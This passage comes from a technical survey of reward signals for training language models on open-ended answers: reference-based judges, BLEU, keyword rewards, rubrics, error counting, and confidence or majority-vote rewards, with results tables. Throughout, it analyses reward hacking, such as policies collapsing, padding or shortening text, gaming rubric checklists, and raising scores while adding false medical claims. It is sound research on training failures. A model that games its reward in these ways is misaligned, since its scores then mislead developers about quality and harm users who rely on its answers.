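$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the model at the start of this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to $\pi_0$. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. The judge affects training only by choosing the two answers.

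| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Imitation, then self-judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Imitation, then self-judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
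| Imitation, then ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Giving the judge references improved all four scores, although the 2.3-point gain for Qwen on Arena-Hard is about the size of the margin of error. The models that judged without references had already learned to imitate the references, so this comparison measures only the effect of using them in judging. Of the 48.1-point rise in Llama's AlpacaEval score, 28.9 points came from imitation, 13.6 from self-judging without references, and 5.6 from showing the judge the references.

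ArmoRM, a preference reward model that scores without references or rubrics, did as well as the judge given references on Llama and slightly worse on Qwen. A developer with a good reward model may therefore gain little from giving a judge references, and one with references may not need to collect preference comparisons. ArmoRM did much worse when training skipped the imitation stage (49.2 on AlpacaEval with Llama), so its high scores also depended on the references used in that stage.

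GPT-4 Turbo graded AlpacaEval and GPT-4o graded Arena-Hard, comparing each policy's answers with those of a GPT-4 model. The graders did not see DeepSeek-V3's references, but they rate DeepSeek-V3's own answers very highly (84.8 and 94.9), so policies that picked up its style may have scored higher. This would have helped both self-judging runs, since both began with imitation, but it would probably have helped the run with references more.

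GPT-4o also sorted the test instructions by type. References helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, they still helped Llama considerably but helped Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model needs more extensive training before it can use a reference well for an open-ended task. A simpler explanation is that a story can be good without resembling the reference, while a program that gives different results from a correct solution is usually wrong.

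With weaker references, written by GPT-4o-mini, Llama reached only 42.6 on AlpacaEval without references in judging and 44.4 with them. On Arena-Hard, it reached 41.7 without them and 58.3 with them, almost as high as with DeepSeek-V3's references. The gains may differ because Arena-Hard leans towards coding and mathematics, where a correct solution is useful whoever wrote it, while AlpacaEval has more open-ended requests. But the 16.6-point gain on Arena-Hard is more than three times the gain from DeepSeek-V3's references, which is surprising enough to justify repeating the run.

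### Counting the words shared with a reference

If references are available, a formula can replace the judge. BLEU combines the shares of an answer's single words and two-, three- and four-word runs that also occur in the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1, e^{\,1 - r/c}\right) \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the share for runs of $n$ words, $c$ is the length of the answer and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor penalises short answers, so an answer half as long as its reference keeps 37% of its score.

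*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used this score as the reward in GRPO. The training prompts were the 5,000, out of 50,000, on which the starting model's answers overlapped least with the references. Other runs used an 8-billion-parameter preference reward model, a random reward, or plain imitation of the references. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks.

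| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Preference reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU came close to training with the reward model on two of the three language models and slightly beat it on the third. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. Two of the researchers also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter policies without knowing which policy wrote which. One rated the BLEU policy's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs. The other did so in 52.5% and preferred the reward model's policy in the remaining 47.5%. In automatic fact-checking, the BLEU policy was more accurate on two of three sets of questions and level with the reward model's policy on the third.

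The good results may depend on how bad the starting answers were. When a model rambles or ignores the requested format, imitating almost any competent reference improves its answers. Overlap with a reference is a worse guide once the answers are good in different ways. If a user wants a name for a café with resident cats and the reference is "The Purring Cup", "Nine Lives Espresso" is just as good but shares no words with it. Chang and colleagues found no such problem on WildBench's creative tasks, where the policy trained with BLEU scored 66.7 and the one trained with a reward model scored 67.2. However, they found BLEU weak at judging mathematics, where equivalent expressions can look different.

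BLEU and similar metrics did worse in other experiments. Shi and colleagues got much less improvement from ROUGE than from a judge that read the same references. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* reports that training with BLEU gave worse results than imitating the references on all three models tested. On a Llama model that had already learned to follow instructions, training with BLEU lowered the average score from 40.9 to 39.4. These runs used different references and a newer reward model than the earlier BLEU study, and they did not select prompts with low overlap, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other.

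### The probability of the reference after reasoning

Two 2025 methods, VeriFree and RLPR, get the reward from the policy itself. The policy first writes out its reasoning $z$ about a prompt $x$. The program then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ in place of the policy's own and reads off the probability that the policy gives it. In VeriFree the reward is the probability of the whole reference,

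$$r(x, z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

where $y^*_t$ is the reference's $t$-th token. This has a simple interpretation. If the policy answered many times after the same reasoning, and a program gave 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0 otherwise, the average reward would equal this probability. The method gets that average without sampling any answers.

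The product becomes tiny for long references. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a ten-token reference gets 0.107, but a 200-token one gets about $4 \times 10^{-20}$. RLPR averages the token probabilities instead:

$$r(x, z) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

Both references then get 0.8. An average is also less sensitive to a single crucial error. If a reference has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08, but the average is still 0.63 even if the unlikely token is the one that matters.

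Neither formula solves the problem of the cat café. If careful reasoning makes 50 names seem equally good, "The Purring Cup" gets a probability of about 2%. Reasoning that happens to dwell on cups and purring gets a higher reward, while reasoning that settles on a better name gets almost none. Unlike BLEU, these methods never use the answer the policy would have written. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* points out that VeriFree and RLPR were tested only on short answers of about ten words, where this matters less.

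### Keywords in the right order

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* proposes a reward that leaves more freedom in wording. GPT-4o-mini lists the key points that an answer to the prompt should cover. For each point it extracts keywords of one or two words from the reference. These make up about 15% of the reference's text. For $M$ key points, the content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(K^m_z, K^m_y)}{\max\left(|K^m_z|, |K^m_y|\right)}$$

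Here $K^m_z$ and $K^m_y$ are the sequences of keywords for point $m$ in the reference and in the answer. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of keywords that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has the keywords "ibuprofen", "warfarin" and "serious bleeding", and an answer has all three but moves "serious bleeding" to the front, the longest shared sequence has two keywords and the answer gets 2/3. Repeating keywords lowers the reward because it increases the denominator. A second reward comes from short programs, also written by GPT-4o-mini, that check whether the answer resembles the reference in length, layout and formatting. The final reward is the average of the two.

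Keywords do not capture what an answer claims. "Ibuprofen with warfarin rarely causes serious bleeding" contains all three keywords in the right order and would get the full content reward for that point, although it contradicts the pharmacist. The method also takes the highest score for each key point from three references, which helps when there are a few good answers but not when there are thousands, since "Nine Lives Espresso" would still need a reference with the same words.

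The experiments compared this reward with most of the alternatives in one set-up, using GRPO on the same 10,000 prompts:

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Imitating the references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Probability of the reference (RLPR) | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| Judge with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
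| Preference reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

The keyword reward scored highest on every model, 2 to 2.5 points above the reward model, which used no reference. The judge with a rubric scored just below the reward model each time. RLPR did reasonably well on these long answers but scored only slightly higher than imitation.

GPT-4.1-mini graded most of the answers, which probably helped the rewards based on references. The references came from GPT-4o-mini, a model by the same developer, so policies trained to resemble them may have acquired a style that the grader scores highly. Programs graded one of the five benchmarks, IFEval, which tests instructions such as word limits. On IFEval, the keyword policy led the reward model's policy by about five points with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with less than two on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Grader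 bias therefore can't fully explain the lead, but training with checks on length and format may have prepared the keyword policy for IFEval's similar checks.

The order of the keywords was essential. When the reward was just the share of keywords that an answer contained, the 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 31.1 to 17.8, because the policy wrote very long answers to include them all. Using one reference instead of three lowered the score by only 0.4 points. Five answers sampled from the policy trained with the keyword reward differed from one another about as much as answers from the policy trained with a reward model. This suggests that the keyword reward did not make the policy repetitive, but five answers are too few to show whether it stopped producing unusual ones.

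Chang and colleagues report that BLEU scores answers up to 48 times faster than their reward model. Replacing a reward model with a formula speeds up training much less than that, because most of the training time goes to generating answers. In these experiments, a training step with the keyword reward was 7% shorter than one with the reward model.

### Rubrics as the reward

Scale AI's experiments with Rubrics as Rewards test what a rubric adds to a judge. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts. GPT-4o wrote a rubric for each prompt after reading a reference answer, and GPT-4o-mini used the rubric to score Qwen's answers. The trained model's HealthBench score was up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained with a judge that gave a plain score from 1 to 10.

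This baseline judge had neither a rubric nor a reference. A smaller experiment separated the two. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts, tested them on 1,000 others and varied what the judge received:

| Given to the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Neither aid | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
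| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

A reference alone and a rubric written without a reference each gave about two thirds of the gain of the best rubric. Using the reference to write the rubric added another four points. Even rubrics written without references by Qwen-7B, a model no larger than the policy, led to a score of 31.9%. For this task, a developer with no references could still get much of the benefit.

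HealthBench is a favourable test for rubrics, however, because it scores answers with rubrics too. A policy that learns to cover every item on a likely checklist will do well whether or not patients would find its answers better. GPT-4o-mini was both the judge in training and the final grader, so any grading mistake that the policy learned to exploit would also raise its test score. This may explain the apparent conflict with the accuracy tests by Shen and colleagues, in which rubrics written from the prompt alone made GPT-4o a worse judge. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, avoids both problems. Among policies trained on science prompts, the one trained with rubrics beat the one trained with the plain judge by at most 7% on this test.

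The researchers also compared ways of turning a rubric into a reward. Implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives one overall score, worked best. Explicit aggregation used fixed weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding pitfalls. One generic rubric for all prompts did worse because it missed what each question required. Detailed weighting did not seem to matter much. On HealthBench, removing the labels marking some criteria as more important raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged.

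A rubric written from a reference relies on the reference's facts. One training question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric gives five points for recommending that dose. If the reference were wrong, a judge following the rubric would mark down answers with the right dose. A rubric can also repeat errors in the question. A chemistry prompt contains the word "immulcifiers", apparently a garbled "emulsifiers". The one-sentence reference does not mention them, but the rubric gives four points for explaining how immulcifiers affect solubility.

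*Checklists Are Better than Reward Models* (2025) extracts a checklist from each general instruction and scores the answers with both language model judges and programs, according to Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) in *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation*. Programs have an advantage on rules such as "use exactly five bullet points". The claim in the 2025 paper's title does not hold everywhere, since in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* the judge with a checklist did slightly worse than the preference reward model on all three policies.

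### Combining rewards

Implicit aggregation is a kind of hybrid, since the judge gives an overall score but sees specific criteria. The judge can give credit for a strength that isn't in the rubric, which a weighted sum cannot do, but it can also ignore a criterion without anyone noticing.

Another approach is to combine scorers that make different mistakes. Chang and colleagues put BLEU and reward model scores on the same scale and averaged them. With one reference per prompt, the average agreed with people's choices between chatbot answers more often than either scorer alone. But they trained their policies on each reward separately, so the result does not show that the combination would also be better for training.

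Developers can also use different rewards for different prompts. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which exact checks for problems with definite answers, combined with rubrics for open-ended questions, worked better than either alone. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* reports a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-3B and 10,000 prompts per run:

| Training prompts and rewards | Mathematics | Open-ended tasks |
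|---|---|---|
| All mathematics, exact checks | 51.9 | 22.6 |
| All open-ended, keyword reward | 49.8 | 31.1 |
| Half mathematics with exact checks, half open-ended with keyword reward | 51.9 | 30.7 |
| Half mathematics with exact checks, half open-ended with reward model | 50.4 | 28.2 |

The mixture with the keyword reward kept the full gain in mathematics and nearly all of the gain on open-ended tasks. This is useful for a developer who wants one model for both, but it doesn't help with scoring an individual essay.

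### Learning from a rubric without a judge

Rezaei and colleagues remove the judge but keep the rubric. They observe that a model scores much higher on a rubric when it can read the rubric before answering. Qwen-2.5-7B's score on medical prompts rose from 33% to 78%. They use the model with access to the rubric as a teacher.

The student, a copy of the same model that reads only the prompt $q$, writes an answer $y$. A frozen copy reads the prompt, the rubric $R$ and the student's answer up to each token, and gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over the answer's $T$ tokens:

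$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid q, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid q, R, y_{<t})\big)$$

$D$ is a form of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Suppose the student has written "For your back pain, take" in reply to the patient on warfarin. A teacher whose rubric requires a warning about bleeding might give "paracetamol" a much higher probability than the student does, and training would then raise the student's probability for that word. A judge would give the whole answer one number, which doesn't show which words earned or lost points.

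The researchers compared self-distillation with GRPO on four Qwen models, with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric judge for GRPO. Self-distillation raised scores by an average of 6.1 points on two medical tests and 4.9 on two science tests, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for GRPO. These differences are too small to favour either method, but GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge for the medical prompts, while self-distillation needed none. With a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, GRPO caught up with self-distillation on medicine when training the 7-billion-parameter model and scored higher on science, by 39.2% to 35.9%.

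GPT-5.4 graded the final answers, so the grader was not the training judge, though it still scored them against rubrics. A separate check looked for false statements, which a rubric may not penalise. A language model extracted the medical claims from the 7-billion-parameter policies' answers and verified them:

| Policy | Claims per answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
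| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After GRPO with a rubric judge | 38.4 | 45.1% |

Multiplying the two columns gives roughly 5 false claims per answer before training, 9 after self-distillation and 17 after GRPO. Both methods raised the rubric score but made the answers less reliable, and GRPO reduced reliability much more. The checker can make mistakes, but they would produce this pattern only if they affected longer answers far more than shorter ones.

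The same experiments also tested a version in which the teacher was given a reference answer instead of the rubric. The untrained model had written that answer with access to the rubric. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% when the teacher was given the reference and 36.8% when it was given the rubric. A reference answer shows only one way of meeting the criteria and may miss some of them. A reference from a stronger model might have done better, because it could have added facts that the model being trained lacked.

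### Counting errors instead of meeting criteria

Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, argue that rubrics derived from references are unsuitable for some tasks. If many outputs are good, a rubric based on one of them may be too specific and penalise the others. If its writer avoids this by leaving out the details, it may be too generic to separate good outputs from bad ones. They propose counting errors when three conditions hold:

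- Many different outputs are acceptable.
- An output is good if it follows the request and has no visible errors.
- The errors fall into a few known types that a judge can find by inspection.

The test case was virtual try-on, in which a model edits a photograph to show a person wearing a different garment. The fabric can hang in many ways, but a wrong sleeve length or a changed face is clearly an error. A judge, GPT-5-mini, scored five aspects of each image from 0 to 1, including the garment's colour and the picture's realism. It silently counted the errors in each aspect, and severe errors, such as the wrong type of garment, pushed the score towards zero. The reward was the average of the five scores.

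Asking the judge to list its errors, so that a program could count them, worked badly. It might find no errors in one image and 17 in another that looked almost the same, partly because it described one fault in several ways. A silent count is harder to check but gave steadier rewards. The researchers trained the same image model with GRPO under each reward, using garments photographed flat or worn by someone else. The table gives the weighted number of errors per image, so lower is better:

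| Training reward | Flat garments, GPT-5 as grader | Worn garments, GPT-5 as grader | Worn garments, Qwen as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.02 | 5.49 | 7.11 |
| Listed errors | 6.03 | 5.72 | not tested |
| Rubric | 5.60 | 5.53 | 5.91 |
| One overall score | 5.37 | 5.28 | 5.55 |
| Silent error count | 5.31 | 5.20 | 5.38 |

Silent counting did best in each column, although its lead over a single overall score was small. The rubric did worse than the overall score throughout. GPT-5 belongs to the same family as the training judge, but Qwen, an unrelated model, ranked the rewards in the same order. A grader that counts errors also favours a policy trained to avoid them. However, that policy still got the highest marks when GPT-5 graded with rubrics (0.883, against 0.850 for the rubric-trained policy on worn garments), so the choice of metric cannot explain the whole result.

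People judged images only to check the metric, and did not compare the trained models. The error count matched their favourite of eight images in 60% of 25 cases, twice as often as a rubric or an overall score did. On two older benchmarks, the researchers compared the trained models' images with real photographs of the same person wearing the garment. The error-counting policy beat the rubric policy on most measures there, but on one benchmark the rubric policy's images were closer to the photographs on a standard measure of visual similarity (0.031 against 0.035, where lower is better).

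The rubrics in this experiment came from the prompt alone, because no ideal image was available. The experiment therefore supports the complaint that such rubrics are too generic, but it does not test whether rubrics derived from a reference are too specific. Error counting also needs a list of aspects to inspect, which amounts to a short generic rubric, but the judge looks for anything wrong with each aspect instead of checking for particular features.

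Whether this would work for text depends mainly on the second condition. A summary or translation is largely good if it has no errors, and a judge could look for omissions, false statements and awkward phrases. The condition fits poetry and advice less well. A poem without faults can still be dull. "Please check with your pharmacist first" contains no mistakes, so a policy trained only to avoid errors could learn to give that reply to every medical question.

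## Training experiments that reward a model's confidence or self-agreement

A policy can also supply its own reward, with no judge, reference or rubric. Certainty rewards use the probabilities that the policy gives to words as it writes an answer. Agreement rewards compare the answer with the policy's other answers to the same prompt. Both rely on the policy being right more often when it is confident or consistent. This is often true in arithmetic, but in a short story the policy may be confident in a phrase only because the phrase is familiar.

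### Rewards based on the model's probabilities

Let $p_t$ be the policy's probabilities for all possible tokens at position $t$ of an answer with $T$ tokens, and let $p_t(y_t)$ be the probability of the token it actually wrote. He and colleagues tested four certainty rewards:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \parallel p_t)$ |
| Token entropy | $-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H(p_t)$ |
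| Average log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t(y_t)$ |
| Sequence probability | $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$ |

$U$ gives every token the same probability, so self-certainty measures how far the policy's token distribution is from uniform. $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. For a vocabulary of four tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.43 and entropy is 0.94. If all four are equally likely, self-certainty is 0 and entropy is 1.39.

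Rewarding the average log-probability of an answer's tokens can encourage padding, while rewarding the probability of the whole sequence encourages brevity. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, and the policy then adds 80 tokens of repeated text, which is easy to predict, with a probability of 0.99 each. The average log-probability rises from −0.51 to −0.11, but the sequence probability falls by more than half because each extra token multiplies it by a number below 1.

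### Rewards based on agreement

Majority voting gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer $a_i$ is the most common among the $G$ responses:

$$r(x,y_i)=\mathbf{1}\Big[a_i=\arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}[a_j=a]\Big]$$

A program can easily tell that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same final answer, but telling whether two pieces of advice match is much harder. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *SERPO* that two medical replies may recommend the same action but differ on when it is unsafe or when to seek help. A vote can then reward an omission that most replies share, or reject a good reply that differs from the rest.

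Semantic clustering compares meanings instead of exact answers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, put two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, which a small language model can check. The reward is the share of the $G$ answers that fall in the same cluster $C(y_i)$:

$$r(x,y_i)=\frac{|C(y_i)|}{G}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight short replies to the patient on warfarin. Five advise against ibuprofen, two call it safe and one says only to ask a pharmacist. The rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, so training reinforces the correct advice. If five replies had called the combination safe, training would have reinforced that instead. (Peer prediction also uses other answers, but it rewards an answer for helping to predict them, not for matching them.)

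Zhang and colleagues skip prompts on which the model's answers already agree, and prompts on which the answers are too scattered for the largest cluster to be reliable. Training with their method on 18,000 questions from many subjects raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, from 32.1% to 50.1%. The researchers attribute the gain to more consistent use of reasoning that the model had already learned. The reward used no reference answers, but the researchers used them to filter out questions whose answers were too long, so the experiment covered questions with fairly short free-text answers.

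Long answers are harder to cluster. One full reply about warfarin may mention paracetamol and another may list warning signs, so neither implies the other. If each of the eight replies forms its own cluster, each gets a reward of 1/8. A looser test might merge every reply on the subject into one cluster and give each a reward of 1. In both cases the rewards are all equal, so GRPO gets no training signal from the prompt.

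*Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) avoids this yes-or-no decision by turning each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Answers close to many others count as more consistent. This method still favours typical answers. If most of the suggested café names play on purring, "Nine Lives Espresso" would be an outlier, however good it is.

### Early gains and later collapse

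He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using majority voting and the four certainty rewards in separate runs. At first, majority voting matched or outperformed training on known answers on three competition benchmarks. Then its reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of responses per problem and the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nearly every setting led to a decline eventually. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. How the models failed depended on the reward:

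| Reward | Result of continued training |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline in accuracy |
| Token entropy | Repetitive text |
| Average log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Sequence probability | Very short answers |

Wrong majority answers seem to cause much of the decline under voting. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares training on true answers, on majority answers, and on majority answers with the wrong ones removed. Training on all the majority answers improved the model briefly and then made it much worse, while removing the wrong ones kept it stable. Before the sharp drop, the majority answers had become less and less accurate. Removing all the wrong ones requires knowing the right answers, so developers without labels cannot use this as a remedy.

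Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found a similar rise and fall in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 problems with each of four certainty rewards: the three averages above and the average gap between the two most likely tokens. The model trained with token entropy solved 16.6% of the LiveCodeBench problems after 30 steps, while the model trained on the results of real program tests solved 15.4% after 100 steps. But the gains from the certainty rewards did not last, and the model trained on self-certainty fell to 9.3% by step 200.

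Over the first 100 training steps, answers from the models trained on certainty shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, while answers from the model trained on program tests were still about 5,300 tokens long. All four certainty rewards are averages, so the formula alone does not explain the shortening. This model normally writes long chains of reasoning with many uncertain steps, and leaving out those steps probably raised its average confidence. The same kind of reward can make one model repetitive and another too brief.

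Confidence also rose for both correct and incorrect programs, which made the reward less useful for distinguishing them. Self-certainty may still be able to replace program tests early in training. When Jin and colleagues switched from self-certainty to program tests after 50 steps, the model reached 15.1%, almost the same as with program tests throughout. Switching after 105 steps gave only 12.0%. They did not test majority voting, because it is hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent without running them.

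### Fewer training problems

The number of training problems affects whether majority voting leads to reward hacking. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, using majority voting as the reward. Training was stable on sets of 32 and 128 problems but led to reward hacking on sets of 512 or more. They suggest that with few problems, the model changes its answers to those problems without changing much else. The trained model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 after training on 32 problems and about twice as high after training on 512.

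Small training sets are common in test-time training, which adapts a model to the questions it has to answer, without using the correct answers. When trained on 40 competition problems, the model improved without collapsing, and it also improved on a second competition that it had not trained on.

In another test, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the model settle on the wrong answers, yet its accuracy on other competitions improved. The gain can't have come from learning correct solutions to the training problems. One explanation for early gains in general, cited by He and colleagues, is that the model learns to use the expected answer format.

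Wrong votes may also do little harm if their effects on the model cancel out. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) therefore asks whether the errors in a batch have a component in common. Ding's theory describes what can happen when questions do push the model in a shared direction, and it gives a critical number of training problems:

$$N_c \approx \frac{2.6}{\lambda^2 \ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly the shared parameters affect each question, and $a$ is the initial log-odds of the preferred answer. $F(a)$ is the initial push towards that answer, and $F^*$ is the largest possible push, 0.096. If the policy initially gives the preferred answer a 62% probability ($a = 0.5$), $F(a)$ is 0.058. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the formula gives about 506 problems, and Ding's simulations gave 536. Doubling $\lambda$ lowers the formula's result to about 126. The similarity to the threshold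 that He and colleagues found is a coincidence, since Ding chose $\lambda$ rather than measuring it in a language model.

The theory was less reliable for real networks, even small ones. It predicted almost no risk of collapse for one confident network, but that network collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two possible answers balanced over a batch. This kept the network from giving the same answer to every input, but its accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on another pattern unrelated to the task.

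*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes a different remedy, which is to block updates to the tokens of the final answer and train only the reasoning before it. A proof under simplified conditions shows that this prevents the model from converging on the same answer to every problem. An essay has no separate final answer to block, so the method does not transfer directly.

Using a small training set does not guarantee stability either. When Jin and colleagues trained directly on the 279 LiveCodeBench test problems, the decline was slower but did not stop. The score of the model trained on self-certainty fell from 16% to 10%.

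### Predicting how much a model will gain

He et al. also use the collapse as a measurement. Their Model Collapse Step is the training step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote reward falls below 1%. A later collapse suggests that the model's initial confidence was a better guide to correctness, and that the model will therefore gain more from training on known answers.

The seven models tested, from three families, collapsed after 14 to 195 training steps. Models that lasted longer gained more from training on known answers. The collapse step predicted this gain better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in 256 attempts with its success rate in one. Finding the collapse step for all seven models took 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training them fully.

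He and colleagues tested the prediction on only seven models, and only on mathematics. They say the measure needs no known answers, but they define a reward's accuracy by comparing it with the reward that the known answer would give. A developer could measure a model's collapse step on mathematics and use it to guess how well the model would learn to write, but no one has shown that this works.

### Free-text answers

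Certainty rewards need no final answer, so developers can apply them to essays without changing the formulas. The same incentives to repeat or shorten text will probably appear. Deciding when to stop training is much harder for essays than for mathematics, because the certainty reward would keep rising whether or not quality declined. Benchmark accuracy reveals the decline in mathematics, but developers would need readers or another scorer to detect it in essays.

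In experiments on images, voting did harm even when the answers were short. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) trained vision-language models by self-agreement to name what was in an image, without a list of choices. After training, one model was less accurate on five of six sets of unfamiliar images, and another was less accurate on all six. On one set, the share of questions with a correct answer among 32 samples fell from 61.5% to 36.6%, so training had removed correct answers that the model used to give. Adding a judge trained on labelled images from other sets gave better results than any of the self-agreement methods tested.

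SERPO keeps the policy's own answers as the source of the reward but does not take a vote. A frozen copy of the starting model compares better and worse answers to a prompt and writes criteria that separate them. Another frozen copy checks each new answer against the criteria. Its score on a criterion is a kind of confidence reward,

$$q=\frac{e^{\ell_T}}{e^{\ell_T}+e^{\ell_F}}$$

where $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$ are the log-probabilities it gives to the verdicts "true" and "false". This measures confidence that the answer meets a particular requirement, not confidence in its wording. It also gives fewer ties than a plain verdict.

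SERPO raised scores on HealthBench by up to 20.6 points. It uses rubrics, although no person or stronger model wrote them. The researchers trained the policy on the same prompts they used for the main test, but without the official rubrics. As with Rubrics as Rewards, a test that uses rubrics may favour a policy trained to meet criteria.

Confidence may be safer for choosing among finished answers than for training, because the model does not learn from the choice. In *Entropy Centroids as Intrinsic Rewards for Test-Time Scaling*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the answer whose uncertain passages come earliest on average. With 64 answers per problem, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on a mathematics competition from 75.7% to 86.7%, while choosing by self-certainty gave 76.7%. On a test of tasks for AI agents, a Qwen model scored 35.0% with the new method,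 25.9% with random choice and 18.0% with self-certainty. These tasks all had checkable results, and there is no obvious reason for a model to be more uncertain at the beginning of a good essay than at the end.

### Correcting the reward for writing

*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (ACL, July 2026) tests a confidence reward on writing. Wang and colleagues first trained a model to imitate good writing samples. In the main experiment, they used half of 20,000 samples for this step and took prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half. They call the model before imitation training the generalist, $\pi_b$, and the model after it the specialist, $\pi_s$.

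The plain confidence reward is the average log-probability of an answer under the specialist. Because the specialist is frozen, the reward for a given answer doesn't change as the policy trains, whereas a majority vote does. But the reward still has the triviality bias derived earlier, so it favours the most predictable text. During training, the policy's entropy fell steadily, and some sample texts became wordier and more repetitive.

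The corrected method, TCER, gives each token $y_t$ the reward

$$r_t=\log \pi_s(y_t)+k\,\big(1-\pi_s(y_t)\big)^{\lambda}\,\log\frac{\pi_s(y_t)+\varepsilon}{\pi_b(y_t)+\varepsilon}$$

where each probability depends on the prompt and the text so far. The first term is the plain confidence reward. The logarithm of the ratio is positive if the specialist gives the token a higher probability than the generalist does, which suggests that the token is typical of the good samples. The factor $(1-\pi_s)^\lambda$ shrinks the correction for tokens that the specialist already finds very likely. The constant $k$ sets the size of the correction, and $\varepsilon$ prevents extreme ratios when a probability is close to zero. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to Ding's.)

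Suppose a story has reached "The sea that morning was". With made-up probabilities and the paper's settings of $k=3$, $\lambda=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.00001$, three possible next words get these rewards:

| Word | Specialist | Generalist | Plain reward | Correction | TCER reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 0.60 | 0.70 | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.58 |
| pewter | 0.10 | 0.01 | −2.30 | +5.59 | +3.29 |
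| loud | 0.01 | 0.02 | −4.61 | −2.04 | −6.64 |

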